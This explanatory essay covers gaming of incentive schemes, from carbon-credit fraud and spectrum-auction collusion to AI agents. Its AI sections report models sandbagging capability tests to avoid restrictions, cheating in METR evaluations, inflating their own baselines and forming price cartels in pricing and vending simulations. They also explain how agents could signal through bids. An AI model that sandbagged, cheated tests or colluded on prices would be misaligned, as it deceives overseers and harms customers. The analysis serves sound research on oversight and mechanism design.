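A sister scheme, Joint Implementation, covered projects in countries that had their own Kyoto targets. Under it, two Russian chemical plants earned credits for destroying HFC-23 and sulphur hexafluoride (SF6), a gas used in electrical equipment. At one of them, in Perm, waste SF6 rose from 2% of useful SF6 output before the plant could earn credits to 16.9% between 2008 and 2010, as Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases* reports. Useful output did not rise to match, so demand for the product can't explain the extra waste. Schneider estimated that the Russian plants received 28 to 33 million credits too many.

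These projects once had some protection against this, but Carbon Pulse's *Three-quarters of JI offsets unlikely to have led to GHG cuts* reports that in 2011 three Russian projects removed safeguards from their project documents and then raised gas production to unprecedented levels. International supervision was optional for host countries, and only 3% of the scheme's credits came from projects that had it.

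In theory, Joint Implementation should have needed little supervision. The host country had to cancel one of the permits it held under its own Kyoto target for every credit it issued. If the credit was bogus, the country would have to make up the difference with cuts elsewhere, so it had a reason to check. But several countries had targets well above what they were going to emit anyway, so they could cancel permits without making further cuts. Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin (2015), in *Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?*, judged about three-quarters of the credits unlikely to be additional, and thought their use might have raised world emissions by some 600 million tonnes.

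The European Union's carbon market had a similar problem when it opened in 2005. Governments had no audited record of what each plant emitted, so they relied heavily on figures from the firms that would receive free permits. A firm that expected to emit 100 tonnes had an incentive to report 110. The first audited figures, published in spring 2006, showed that emissions in 2005 had been about 4% lower than the number of permits. The permit price fell by more than half within weeks. By the end of 2007 it was close to zero, because firms could not carry their spare permits into the next trading period.

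Some of that surplus may reflect real cuts, so it isn't an exact measure of how much firms exaggerated. For the period beginning in 2008, the European Commission had the audited figures and reduced many of the totals that governments proposed. This dealt with the inflated estimates, although a recession soon produced another surplus by shrinking industrial output. (The market also suffered from tax fraud, which did not depend on the size of the cap.)

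A cap based on emitters' own forecasts can thus be exaggerated in the same way as a baseline. But it still limits total emissions, and the regulator can tighten it once for everyone, whereas a credit scheme needs a separate estimate of *U* for every project.

### Reductions that would have happened anyway

A wind farm can't produce extra waste to earn more credits, but it may earn credits even if it would have been built without them. Calel, Colmer and colleagues (2025), in *Do carbon offsets offset carbon?*, tested for this in India without estimating any farm's profits. They looked for pairs of farms built in the same state and year, where the one with credits was larger, windier and closer to the electricity grid than the one without. If investors were willing to build the worse farm without credits, they would very likely have built the better one without them too.

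One such farm, at Jangi in Gujarat, had a capacity of 91.8 megawatts and received credits. Ten miles away at Surajbari, a developer completed a 7.5-megawatt farm in the same year without credits, on a less windy site three miles further from a substation. At least 52% of the credits approved for Indian wind farms went to projects like the one at Jangi. In an earlier draft, *Do carbon offsets offset carbon?* (2021), Calel, Colmer and colleagues counted 265 such projects among 472 registered farms and calculated that a lottery would have wasted fewer credits.

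Developers who applied for credits might have faced higher costs that don't appear in the data, such as more expensive loans. The researchers therefore cut the registered farms' estimated output and raised their connection costs by as much as 20%, and the results remained similar. The 52% is also a minimum, because even without credits, investors might have built some of the farms that had no worse neighbour.

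*Firm Selection and Growth in Carbon Offset Markets* (Chen, Ryan and Xu, 2025) compared Chinese manufacturers that sold carbon credits with similar firms that never applied. In the four years after a project began, the sellers' emissions rose by 49% relative to the other firms' emissions, although the average project had promised a cut of about 20%. Using a model of how firms invest, the paper attributed 35 percentage points of the rise to selection, because firms that were about to grow were more likely to get projects. It attributed the other 14 points to the projects themselves, because more efficient equipment made production cheaper and the firms produced more.

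The 14 points would be a problem even with a perfect test of additionality. The scheme paid for equipment that should reduce emissions per unit of output, but it did not limit how much firms produced.

The board had tried to screen out projects that were profitable without credits. It approved only 56% of the proposals in the sample, and was less likely to approve those with high stated returns. In an earlier draft, Chen, Ryan and Xu (2024) used their model to simulate stricter and looser screening, and found that about 30% of credits went to non-additional firms almost regardless of how strict the screening was. Stricter screening discouraged firms that needed the money about as much as firms that didn't. VoxDev's *Paying to pollute* (2025), the researchers' summary, puts the net loss to the world at roughly $65 billion and recommends regulating emissions from all sources instead.

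Probst, Toetzke and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects*, combined 14 studies of 2,346 projects, which together had received almost a billion credits, or about a fifth of all those ever issued. They included only studies with a randomised trial or a credible comparison, such as similar land outside the project. They estimated that less than 16% of the credits stood for real cuts, with large differences between types of project:

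| Type of project | Share of credits that stood for real cuts |
|---|---|
| HFC-23 destruction | 68% |
| Avoided deforestation | 25% |
| SF6 destruction | 16% |
| Efficient cookstoves | 11% |
| Wind power in China | 0% |
| Improved forest management in the US | 0% |

The zeros mean the underlying studies found no statistically significant effect, so the true figures could be somewhat higher. But most of the studies checked only some of the ways a project can receive too many credits.

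HFC-23 destruction, the most notorious type of project, did best. Credits and legal requirements are the only reasons to destroy the gas, so the destruction was almost certainly additional and the only excess credits came from the extra waste. A wind farm also sells electricity, and its income from credits is usually too small to decide whether anyone builds it. The designer therefore faces a trade-off in setting the payment. If it is large compared with the cost of the work, it will be why people do the work, but it also makes cheating worthwhile. If it is small, people have little reason to cheat, but most of the money goes to those who would have done the work anyway.

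The 68% comes from only a few plants. Munnings and colleagues reached an even more favourable result for the twelve they studied, finding that uncredited cuts nearly equalled excess credits. The plants' baselines stayed at early-2000s output while demand for refrigerant grew, so *B* eventually fell below *U*. That finding depends on projections of what the plants would have done without the scheme, which nobody can observe.

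### AI agents that set their own baselines

A company might pay the provider of an AI agent for reducing the time it takes to resolve customer complaints, compared with the month before. Suppose the agent can already resolve a complaint in six hours. If it takes ten hours in the first month and six in the second, the provider is paid for a four-hour improvement that required no new ability. If the provider instead earns a fee for each security flaw the agent fixes, the agent has the same opportunity as the refrigerant maker, because it can write flaws into the code and then fix them.

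Rewarding a model for improvement during training carries the same risk. Suppose the reward is the score at the end of a task minus the score at the start, and the model can affect both. Lowering the starting score by one point then raises the reward as much as raising the final score by one point. Training would therefore make low starting scores more common, whether or not the model had planned them.

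For software, though, the designer can often observe something very close to *U*. The company can give a random share of complaints to another system, or run the same job with and without the agent. Carbon regulators could not rerun a year in China without the credits. The comparison works only if the agent cannot influence the other system's results. The company must also choose which jobs the agent gets, because the agent could otherwise pick jobs that would have gone well anyway, much as fast-growing Chinese firms ended up with the projects.

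*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) cites experiments in which AI models deliberately did badly after reading that a high score would lead to restrictions or to the removal of the ability being tested. A model that holds back to earn an improvement bonus would need the same skill, but the models in these experiments were avoiding a loss, so the evidence does not show how often models would hold back for a bonus.

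### Permissions that depend on a test

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI also test models for dangerous abilities, and their policies require stronger safeguards before they deploy a model that scores high enough. If a lower score means fewer restrictions, a capable model has an incentive to underperform when those restrictions would hinder its goals.

Bergemann and colleagues build a general theory of such situations. In it, the designer knows neither what an AI agent wants nor what it can do. The designer first commits to rules that turn each report from the agent into rewards and permissions. A report can be a test score, a track record or an answer to a question. The agent then reports and acts, so the rules have to make it both honest and obedient. They must also deter it from combining dishonesty with disobedience, by pretending to be weak and then using the abilities it hid.

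The theory differs from ordinary mechanism design mainly in who can imitate whom. In an auction, a bidder can claim any value for the item. An AI agent can hide ability by failing a test it could have passed, but it can't fake ability by passing a test that is beyond it. In this theory, a version of the revelation principle still holds, but it requires obedience as well as honesty.

The sandbagging example is easiest to follow with a spending limit. Suppose the right amount to spend on a job is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $1,000. The agent knows the right amount but prefers to overspend by a fixed sum, called its bias. The designer can't check the right amount and can only set a limit. The loss from a mistake grows with the square of its size.

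If the bias is $250, the best limit is $750. The agent then hits the limit whenever the right amount is above $500. In those cases the right amount averages $750, so the limit is correct on average. In general, the best limit is $1,000 minus the bias, or the largest purchase the agent can manage, if that is smaller.

Now suppose that there are two kinds of agent, equally common. The weak kind can manage purchases of up to $800 and the strong kind can manage any. If the strong kind is less biased, testing works perfectly:

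| | Weak agent's bias | Strong agent's bias | Best limits if the designer knew everything | What testing achieves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abler agents less biased | $400 | $100 | $600 weak, $900 strong | Exactly these limits |
| Abler agents more biased | $100 | $400 | $800 weak, $600 strong | Nothing; one limit of about $710 for both |

In the first case, the strong agent gains by showing its ability, and the weak one can't imitate it. In the second, the strong agent would fail the test on purpose to get the $800 limit, so the designer can't lower the limit as scores rise. The best option left is a single limit that is too tight for one kind of agent and too loose for the other. Bergemann and colleagues prove both results for a continuous range of abilities. If bias first rises with ability and then falls, testing helps partly, because the designer can give a middle group one common limit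 and a higher limit to agents that prove themselves exceptionally able.

The result depends on several strong assumptions. The designer must know how bias varies with ability, even without knowing which agent it is dealing with. The agent must know the right action exactly and behave as if it understood what its score will lead to. It need not actually understand this, because if developers keep retraining models that score high on dangerous tests, the models that remain will be those that happen to score low. The example also allows only upper limits and runs only once, so the designer never revises the rules after seeing what the agent did.

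Recent evidence conflicts most with the claim that agents cannot fake ability. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in METR's tests to try to score higher than its honest work would have. If the weak, heavily biased agent can cheat in this way, it gets the $900 limit meant for the strong agent, and testing no longer works even in the good case. A designer who relies on the theory therefore has to secure the test against cheating first.

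Nobody knows which of the two cases describes real models. The o3 results give a slight reason to worry because reward-seeking grew with training, but reward-seeking is only one kind of bias. Developers can also try to make ability harder to hide. Adding a little random noise to a model's parameters may expose sandbagging, and further training may bring out the missing skill. But Bergemann and colleagues note that hidden abilities have tended to survive such countermeasures, and that models can resist the training by never trying the behaviour it would reward.

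A developer who can't tell which case applies could give every agent the same limit. This loses nothing if the more capable agents are more biased. If they are less biased, a common limit of $710 would be $190 below the best limit for the strong agent and $110 above the best limit for the weak one.

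## Bidders who coordinate through their bids

Bidders who want a low price usually need each other's cooperation, because a single rival who keeps bidding will push the price up. Auction rules often forbid them to discuss strategy, but when a seller offers many items at once and publishes every bid, rivals can communicate through the bids and punish anyone who ignores the message.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American telecoms regulator, has sold radio spectrum since 1994. In an auction that ran from August 1996 to January 1997, it offered 1,479 licences, three in each of 493 local markets. Bidding took place in rounds, and a new bid typically had to beat the old one by about 10%. After each round the FCC published every bid and the bidder's name. Bidding stayed open on every licence until a round passed with no new bids on any of them, so a firm that was losing in one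 market could always respond in another.

### U.S. West and McLeod

U.S. West and McLeod both wanted a licence for Rochester, Minnesota, which was market number 378. McLeod also held the high bids in several Iowa markets where U.S. West had shown no interest. These are some of their bids, in dollars:

| Round | Rochester (market 378) | Waterloo, Iowa | Marshalltown, Iowa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | | McLeod 287,000 | McLeod 56,000 |
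| 59 | U.S. West 875,000 | U.S. West 313,378 | |
| 60 | | McLeod 345,000 | |
| 62 | McLeod 963,000 | | |
| 64 | U.S. West 1,059,000 | | U.S. West 62,378 |
| 65 | | | McLeod 69,000 |

Most bids were in whole thousands, so the 378 at the end of U.S. West's Iowa bids was easy to notice. McLeod took back both Iowa markets, with bids $71,000 higher in total, and stopped bidding for Rochester. The punishment cost U.S. West nothing because McLeod outbid it each time, and U.S. West's only risk was being left with a licence it didn't want.

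Cramton and Schwartz (1999), in *Collusive Bidding in the FCC Spectrum Auctions*, searched all 23,157 bids for similar behaviour, looking for firms that had just lost a high bid to a rival and then bid against that rival in a market they had previously ignored. They found 37 episodes, and in 19 of them the punishing firm won the licence it wanted within five rounds. The evidence is circumstantial because a list of bids doesn't show what the bidders intended.

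Codes worked in 12 of 23 episodes, about as often as retaliation without a code, which worked in 7 of 14. When NorthCoast and NextWave were fighting over Canton, Ohio, NorthCoast bid for Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, where NextWave had held the high bid for about a hundred rounds. NextWave took Harrisburg back and gave up on Canton.

### What the signals were worth

Only six of the 153 bidders signalled regularly, but they won about 40% of the spectrum by population covered. They paid $2.50 per person covered for two of the three licences in each market, while other bidders paid $4.34. The two groups paid about the same for the third licence, which the FCC had reserved for smaller firms and where competition was stronger.

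Much of the gap comes from Sprint, which never signalled and paid $6.16 per person. Without Sprint, the average for non-signallers was $3.58. After adjusting for Sprint and for differences between markets, Cramton and Schwartz estimated that signallers still paid about 30% less than non-signallers ($3.06 compared with $4.41).

Yet the licences that firms won by signalling did not clearly sell for less. Judging by the prices of similar licences, they should have brought in only $12 million to $17.5 million more, in an auction that raised over $2 billion. Cramton and Schwartz think this comparison is misleading. Firms signal when a rival is driving up the price, so signals appear in the most contested markets. The threat of punishment may also have kept rivals away from other licences, where nobody needed to signal. Looking only at price wars would be misleading in the same way, because the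 fear of one may keep prices high the rest of the time by stopping firms from competing.

This is plausible, but comparing bidders also has a weakness, because the six firms chose to signal and may also have been better at finding cheap licences or quicker to leave expensive contests. Salmon, a former FCC economist, judged in *Preventing Collusion between Firms in Auctions* (2003) that attempts to collude in the FCC's auctions had largely failed, with this auction as a possible exception.

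### An offer to split the market

In October 1999 Germany auctioned ten blocks of mobile-phone spectrum to its four operators. Each new bid had to be at least 10% above the last. Mannesmann opened with 18.18 million marks per megahertz on blocks 1 to 5 and 20 million on blocks 6 to 10. The blocks were interchangeable except for one larger block, so the price difference had no obvious commercial reason. Raising 18.18 million by 10% gives 19.998 million, so T-Mobil could take the first five blocks for almost exactly 20 million marks per megahertz and leave Mannesmann the other five at the same price.

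T-Mobil did this in the second round. The two smaller operators withdrew, and the auction ended when nobody bid in the third round. One of T-Mobil's managers denied any agreement, but said the company had "interpreted Mannesman's first bid as an offer".

Klemperer treats this as collusion. Grimm, Riedel and Wolfstetter (2001), in *Low Price Equilibrium in Multi-Unit Auctions*, argue that two firms acting separately would have done the same. Their argument rests on demand reduction, which means bidding for fewer items than one wants at the current price in order to pay less for the rest. They had advised one of the bidders, but the argument doesn't depend on what the firms intended.

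Suppose two licences are for sale, each worth 100 to Ana and 80 to Ben. If they both bid up to their values, Ana wins both licences at 80 each and gains 40. If they instead take one licence each at a price of 1, Ana gains 99, Ben gains 79, and the seller gets 2 instead of 160. When Ben wants only one licence, he has no reason to bid further, so the auction ends this way without any signal or threat. When he wants both, the split depends on him expecting Ana to answer a bid on her licence with a bid on his. He then prefers the split too, because competing would gain him nothing.

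The German firms were in the second situation, since both could have used more than five blocks. In the model by Grimm and colleagues, a firm that bids on a sixth block prompts its rival to win back its fifth, so the first firm ends up with the same five blocks at a higher price. In a simplified version, an even split at a low price is the only reasonable equilibrium. A rule intended to stop bidders from delaying their bids made the split easier. A firm that bid on only five blocks could never again bid on more, so T-Mobil's five bids also committed it not to compete for the rest.

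If this explanation is right, a ban on agreements would not have helped, because the bidders had made no agreement. But the model assumes two bidders who know each other's values. In Germany's 2000 auction of the next generation of licences, Mannesmann signalled again while six bidders were still competing. According to Salmon, T-Mobil either missed the signal or refused it, and the firms bid another €2.5 billion before reaching the division that Mannesmann had suggested.

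Even six bidders can split the lots among themselves. In Austria's auction that year, six firms each took two of the twelve lots for little more than the minimum price. Telekom Austria, the largest, had announced beforehand that it would be satisfied with two lots but would bid for a third if a rival did. Equal shares were an obvious solution, and no firm had to decode signals from its rivals.

### Threats hidden in electricity bids

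Sealed bids can also contain threats when every winner gets the same price. In many wholesale electricity markets, generators offer power at various prices. The operator accepts the cheapest offers until it has enough power, then pays all of them the price of the most expensive offer it accepted.

Suppose the operator needs 100 units, and two generators each offer 49 units at £0 and the rest at £100. The operator has to accept two of the £100 units, which sets the price of all 100 units at £100. A generator can take one extra unit by offering it at £99. To take more, it has to displace some of its rival's £0 offers, and then the price of every unit falls to £0. The £0 offers therefore protect each generator's share without reducing its revenue, as long as both keep to this split.

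Klemperer describes the same trick for buyers, who can bid very high prices for quantities below their agreed shares. Britain's energy regulator believed that electricity generators were colluding implicitly in this kind of market. In March 2001 it switched to an exchange followed by sealed offers, with each generator paid the price it had named. A £0 offer now earned nothing, so it was no longer a free threat. But generators had to predict the market price to bid well, which is harder for small firms and might discourage new ones. The same companies also still competed every day, so they could punish one another in later auctions.

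### How patient colluders must be

Sellers who compete repeatedly can keep prices high without an agreement, which economists call tacit collusion. Suppose *n* equal sellers charge the same high price and share a total profit of π per period, so each earns π/*n*. One seller can undercut the others slightly and take the whole π, but only until the others notice and start a price war in which no seller ever makes a profit again.

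Let δ be how much a seller values a pound of next period's profit compared with a pound today. Keeping the high price forever is worth

(π/*n*)(1 + δ + δ² + …) = (π/*n*) / (1 − δ)

and cheating is worth π. Collusion holds if the first amount is at least as large as the second, which requires

δ ≥ 1 − 1/*n*

Three sellers therefore need a δ of at least 0.667, and eight need at least 0.875. If the total profit is £24 per period, three colluding sellers earn £8 each and eight earn £3 each. A seller who cheats earns £24 in either group, so cheating is more tempting in the larger one.

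This does little to prevent collusion when rivals respond quickly. At an interest rate of 10% a year, the daily δ is about 0.9997, which by the formula would let nearly 4,000 sellers collude. In practice, large groups fail for other reasons. Salmon points out that a larger group is more likely to have incompatible plans, and that one bidder who misreads a signal can spoil the arrangement for everyone. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found that pairs of equally patient AI agents kept prices above the competitive level, but that pairs with unequal patience were less successful.

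Collusion is harder to sustain when cheating takes longer to detect. If rivals take *k* periods to detect it, the cheat collects π in each of them, and the condition for collusion becomes δᵏ ≥ 1 − 1/*n*. With a δ of 0.9, eight sellers can collude if they detect cheating after one period but not after two, because 0.9² is 0.81, below the required 0.875. Three sellers can collude with a delay of three periods but not four. A designer can therefore weaken collusion by making it harder to see who did what, even if the sellers remain just as patient.

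### Fixed steps and hidden names

The FCC's simplest fix was to make bidders choose from a short menu of amounts instead of typing in their own. The menu usually had nine amounts, starting at the minimum bid. Marshall and Marx point out in *The Vulnerability of Auctions to Bidder Collusion* that an honest bidder offering hundreds of millions of dollars has no use for the last three digits. Removing them therefore does almost no harm to honest bidders.

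The menu prevented codes like 378, but bidders could still retaliate. In a 2006 auction that used it, T-Mobile had held the high bid on Hawaii for about sixty rounds when a smaller firm, Cavalier Wireless, outbid it. T-Mobile took Hawaii back and, in the same round, bid on Columbia, Missouri, which Cavalier had been winning and T-Mobile bid on at no other point in the auction. Cavalier reclaimed Columbia and never bid on Hawaii again.

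In 2008 the FCC also hid bidders' names until the end of the auction. Bajari and Yeo (2008), in *Auction Design and Tacit Collusion in FCC Spectrum Auctions*, examined whether these changes had worked:

| Auction | Rules | Bids more than 5% above the minimum | Episodes of apparent retaliation, strictest and loosest definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995–96 | Free amounts, names shown | 4.3% | Not counted |
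| 2006 | Menu, names shown | 1.1% | 38 and 317 |
| 2008 | Menu, names hidden | 0.03% | 17 and 275 |

The 2008 auction had more than twice as many bids as the 2006 one, and retaliation per bid fell by about 80% on the strictest definition and 60% on the loosest. This suggests that hiding bidders' names helped reduce retaliation. But bidders in 2008 could not see whom they were retaliating against, so many of the apparent retaliations that year were probably coincidences. If so, some of those in 2006 probably were too, and the counts are only a rough measure of collusion.

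Bajari and Yeo are cautious about concluding that the new rules made collusion harder. The auctions sold different licences to different companies, and the later ones had higher minimum bids. Limiting bidders to a menu of bids also reduces large jumps simply because the menu includes fewer of them. The data fit that conclusion, but can't show how much collusion there was before or after.

Hiding bidders' names also has drawbacks for honest bidders. MetroPCS, a smaller operator, objected that firms like itself used the names of rival bidders to reassure their lenders that a licence was worth the price. A bidder that knows who is winning nearby licences can also work out which technical standard its neighbours will use. The standard affects the price of handsets and whether customers can use their phones in other regions. Marshall and Marx add that secrecy makes it easier for a corrupt auctioneer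 to cheat, although they consider this a small risk when software runs the auction.

Some newer auctions hide bidders' names and don't let bidders choose prices. In Canada's sale of 3800 MHz spectrum, which *Beyond Revenue and Welfare* (2025) analyses, the seller announced rising prices and bidders stated which licences they wanted. They saw the total demand for each licence but not their rivals' individual bids. These rules make it hard to send coded messages through bids, but bidders still have an incentive to reduce demand. If only two bidders remain, each can subtract its own demand from the total and see when the other has cut back.

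Lawrence Ausubel proposed a payment rule to discourage demand reduction. As the price rises, a bidder secures an item as soon as the others' demand has fallen far enough to guarantee it one, and pays the current price. Continuing to bid for a second item can't raise the price of the first, so a bidder has no reason to hold back. The rule worked well in simple laboratory auctions. In a more complicated one, people kept bidding on a third item they had no use for, and the items often went to the wrong bidders.

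### A sealed final round

Klemperer proposed the Anglo-Dutch auction, which starts with open bidding and ends with sealed bids. When a single item is for sale, the price rises until two bidders remain. Each then submits one sealed bid, no lower than the current price, and the higher bidder wins and pays what they bid.

A final round of sealed bids makes it safe to betray a partner. Suppose Ana and Ben have agreed to take one licence each at a price of 1. In the sealed round, Ana can bid 1 for her licence and 2 for Ben's, and win both for 3. By the time Ben finds out, the auction is over and he can't retaliate. Ben can reason the same way, so neither has much reason to trust the deal. The sealed round also gives a weak bidder some chance of winning, because the strong one will bid less than the licence is worth to it in the hope of a bargain. This may attract more bidders to the auction.

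The same uncertainty means the item sometimes goes to a bidder who values it less. Managers may also dislike the format. When Brazil sold the state bank Banespa by sealed bids, the winner offered over 7 billion reals, more than three times the next bid, and had to explain to its shareholders why it had overpaid by about 5 billion.

The case for the Anglo-Dutch format is mostly theoretical. Evidence from American timber sales suggests that sealed bidding attracts more bidders and earns sellers more than open bidding, but those sales did not combine the two, as the Anglo-Dutch format does. A sealed round does little to prevent collusion among firms that regularly bid against each other, since they can use the next auction to punish any firm that stops colluding.

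### Whether the repairs would work on AI agents

AI agents have already divided markets without talking. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which language models ran two firms that could both sell two products. Each firm withdrew from the product that its rival could make more cheaply, so each kept its own half, as the German operators did. But the cost differences made this division easy to find, and specialising by cost is partly efficient, so the result is weaker evidence of collusion than an even split of identical items would be.

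Experiments on pricing provide similar evidence. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) found prices above the competitive level and reports that this result extends to auctions. *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (2026) found that learning algorithms kept simulated electricity profits above the competitive level, especially where the network limited how much power could flow. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), AI sellers coordinated more when they could message each other. Blocking messages is therefore worthwhile, but it doesn't stop agents from signaling through their bids, as U.S. West did.

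Restricting bids to a menu might also be less effective against AI agents than against people. Three bids with nine possible amounts each allow 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 different messages, enough to name any of the 493 markets in the 1996 auction. People rarely varied their bids this way, and about 99% of bids in the FCC's later auctions were exactly the minimum. An AI agent could easily keep track of such a code, although its rivals would have to know it too. Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2026) found in *When Numbers Start Talking* that number strings exchanged by GPT-4o agents became strongly structured only when the researchers told the agents to use the strings to communicate. GPT-4o is an old model, so this is weak evidence about what current models could work out for themselves.

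A marketplace operator can cut the menu to a single amount with little effect on honest bidders, since almost all of them bid the minimum anyway. It can also have each AI agent submit its values once and let the operator's own software do the bidding. Ausubel and Paul Milgrom suggested a final round of this kind for spectrum auctions. The agents could then no longer signal or retaliate during the auction. But Ana's agent could still report that a second licence is worth nothing to her, and if Ben's did the same, the seller would again get almost nothing.

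Changing the auction format should have some effect on AI agents. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (2025) found that formats rank in the same order for language models as for people. But a sealed final round works only if each bidder is willing to bid against the other. Two AI agents with the same owner, or with instructions to maximise their joint profit, would have no reason to do that.

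## AI sellers that stop competing on price

Tacit collusion is easier when competitors can see each other's bids or prices. An auctioneer can hide bids by ending with a sealed round, but a shop has to post its prices where rivals can see them. Many firms now use software to set prices, and researchers have been testing whether the software learns to collude.

Researchers compare the sellers' prices with two reference points. The competitive price is the one at which no seller could earn more that day by changing only its own price. The monopoly price is what one owner of all the shops would charge. Most of the studies use the same simulated market, where each unit costs the seller 1.00 and a seller loses more customers the further it raises its price. With two sellers, the competitive price is about 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.92. Researchers usually count any lasting price well above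 the competitive level as collusion, and some also check whether sellers punish a rival that cuts its price.

### Algorithms that learn by trial and error

In 2020 Emilio Calvano and three colleagues put Q-learning algorithms in charge of the sellers. Such an algorithm keeps a table with an entry for each combination of yesterday's prices and a possible price today. The entry estimates the profit that will follow, counting later profit for less. After each day the algorithm updates the entry it has just used:

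new entry = (1 − α) × old entry + α × (today's profit + δ × best entry for tomorrow)

Here α is the speed of learning and δ is the weight on the future. If α is 0.15, the old entry is 10, today's profit is 3 and tomorrow's best entry multiplied by δ is 9, the new entry is 0.85 × 10 + 0.15 × (3 + 9) = 10.3. The algorithm mostly chooses the price with the highest entry, but sometimes tries a random one.

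These algorithms settled on prices above the competitive level, although nobody had programmed them to collude. They had also learned to punish price cuts. When one seller cut its price, the other did too, and then both raised their prices again.

Economists still argue about what this means. Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin showed that similar prices can arise simply because the algorithms explore too little. The result also depends on the type of algorithm. In *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026), Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues paired seven standard algorithms in every combination, in a market where the cheapest seller gets every customer. After ten million rounds, prices in 25 of the 28 pairings were close to the competitive level.

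Q-learning is also too slow for most shops. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* trained its Q-learning sellers until their preferred prices stayed the same for 100,000 rounds, or 274 years if sellers set prices once a day. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) adds that competitors may be able to exploit such algorithms.

The best evidence from a real market comes from a 2024 study of German petrol stations by Stephanie Assad and colleagues. Where two stations competed locally, profit margins rose after both adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. This suggests that competition weakened, because a single adopter should also have gained if the software were only better at predicting demand. But the stations chose whether to adopt the software, so other differences between them could explain part of the rise.

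### Language models get there faster

Fish and colleagues found the high prices with GPT-4 agents in the two-seller market. Their prompt instructed each agent to maximise long-run profit and included recent prices and the agent's own notes, but did not mention coordination. Prices rose within a few dozen rounds, and the agents often expressed concern about price wars in their notes.

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* ran the same kind of market with a small open model from DeepSeek. Two sellers told to value next round's profit at 95% of this round's settled on a price of 1.80 after about 195 rounds, which was 22% above the competitive price and nearly three-quarters of the way from there to the monopoly price. Two sellers told to consider only the current round's profit settled on 1.47. With GPT-5-mini, a more capable model, the price under the 95% instruction reached 2.31, which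 is above the monopoly price.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes pricing games with three to eight AI agents. Each agent bought stock at a wholesale price of 10 and tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by round 3. One had argued in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents matched each other's prices to the penny using a public listings board.

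Anthropic doesn't report how these prices compared with competitive or monopoly prices. Agreeing on minimum prices is plainly collusion. Matching prices are weaker evidence of it, because competing sellers with identical costs also end up charging the same price. Matching harms customers only if the shared price is well above the competitive price.

Models also differ in how readily they collude when they can talk. *emergent price fixing by llm auction agents* gave older models an optional chat channel in simulated auctions and scored each game for illegal conduct. Grok 4 scored at least 7 in 75% of its games, and Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 32%.

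### Cartels between vending machines

Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents, runs a longer competition called Vending-Bench Arena. Each agent starts with $500 and operates a vending machine at the same location as its rivals for a simulated year. It buys stock, sets prices and can email the other agents, and its score is its final bank balance.

In July 2026 the competitors were GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3. According to a TechCrunch account quoted by Reece (2026), all three were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle when Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. The others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its price to $2.14. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 broke the most truces, with 11 across all runs, compared with two for Sol and one for Kimi. Opus 5 also noted at one point that price-fixing could violate the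 Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, but later proposed minimum prices anyway.

TechFeed gives final balances of about $7,400 for Sol, $7,000 for Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi. These reports give no competitive or monopoly price, so it is hard to tell how much the cartels cost customers. Opus 5's average of $11,182 in the single-seller version of the test can't serve as the monopoly profit, because the three rivals together ended with more. The many broken truces may also have kept prices down for much of the year.

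Newer models have not become steadily less prone to price collusion. Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel in an earlier Arena contest. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 still joined cartels, but less than its predecessors. The later Claude Fable 5 was the only model to initiate price collusion when it faced Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* adds that Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations.

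### When rivals use different models

Vending-Bench Arena mixes models but has no comparable contest among copies of one model, so it can't show whether mixing helps. Jun Yeong Lee tested this in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, with four AI sellers that could not communicate. The models were the cheapest from each of four companies: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash.

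With four sellers, the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price 2.05. A seller earns 0.08 per round if everyone charges the competitive price and 0.20 if everyone charges the monopoly price. A seller who drops to 1.50 while the others stay at 2.05 earns 0.34 and leaves each of them with 0.08. Lee measured how much of the extra monopoly profit the sellers captured, so an average profit of 0.14 would count as 50%. Each market ran 20 times for 200 rounds, and these are averages for the last 50:

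| Models running the four sellers | Average price | Share of extra monopoly profit |
|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 1.91 | 79% |
| Four Gemini | 2.29 | 72% |
| Four DeepSeek | 1.51 | 24% |
| Four GPT | 2.62 | −15% |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 92% |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 1.82 | 73% |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 1.56 | 33% |
| Two Gemini, two GPT | 2.06 | 35% |
| Two Claude, two GPT | 1.55 | −4% |
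| Two GPT, two DeepSeek | 1.55 | −11% |
| One of each | 1.41 | 2% |

In most runs with four GPT sellers, prices drifted so far above the monopoly level that many customers stopped buying, so the negative figure doesn't mean that the sellers competed.

Mixing two models sometimes made customers worse off. Every Gemini seller opened at 3.00 and every Claude seller at 2.50. Prices fell for about 30 rounds and then mostly stopped moving, tending to settle higher in markets with Gemini. The Gemini sellers gained less than the sellers they were paired with. When paired with DeepSeek sellers, they charged 1.85 on average and captured 59% of the extra profit, while the DeepSeek sellers charged 1.79 and captured 87%. Fining the firm that led prices up would therefore penalize the one that profited less.

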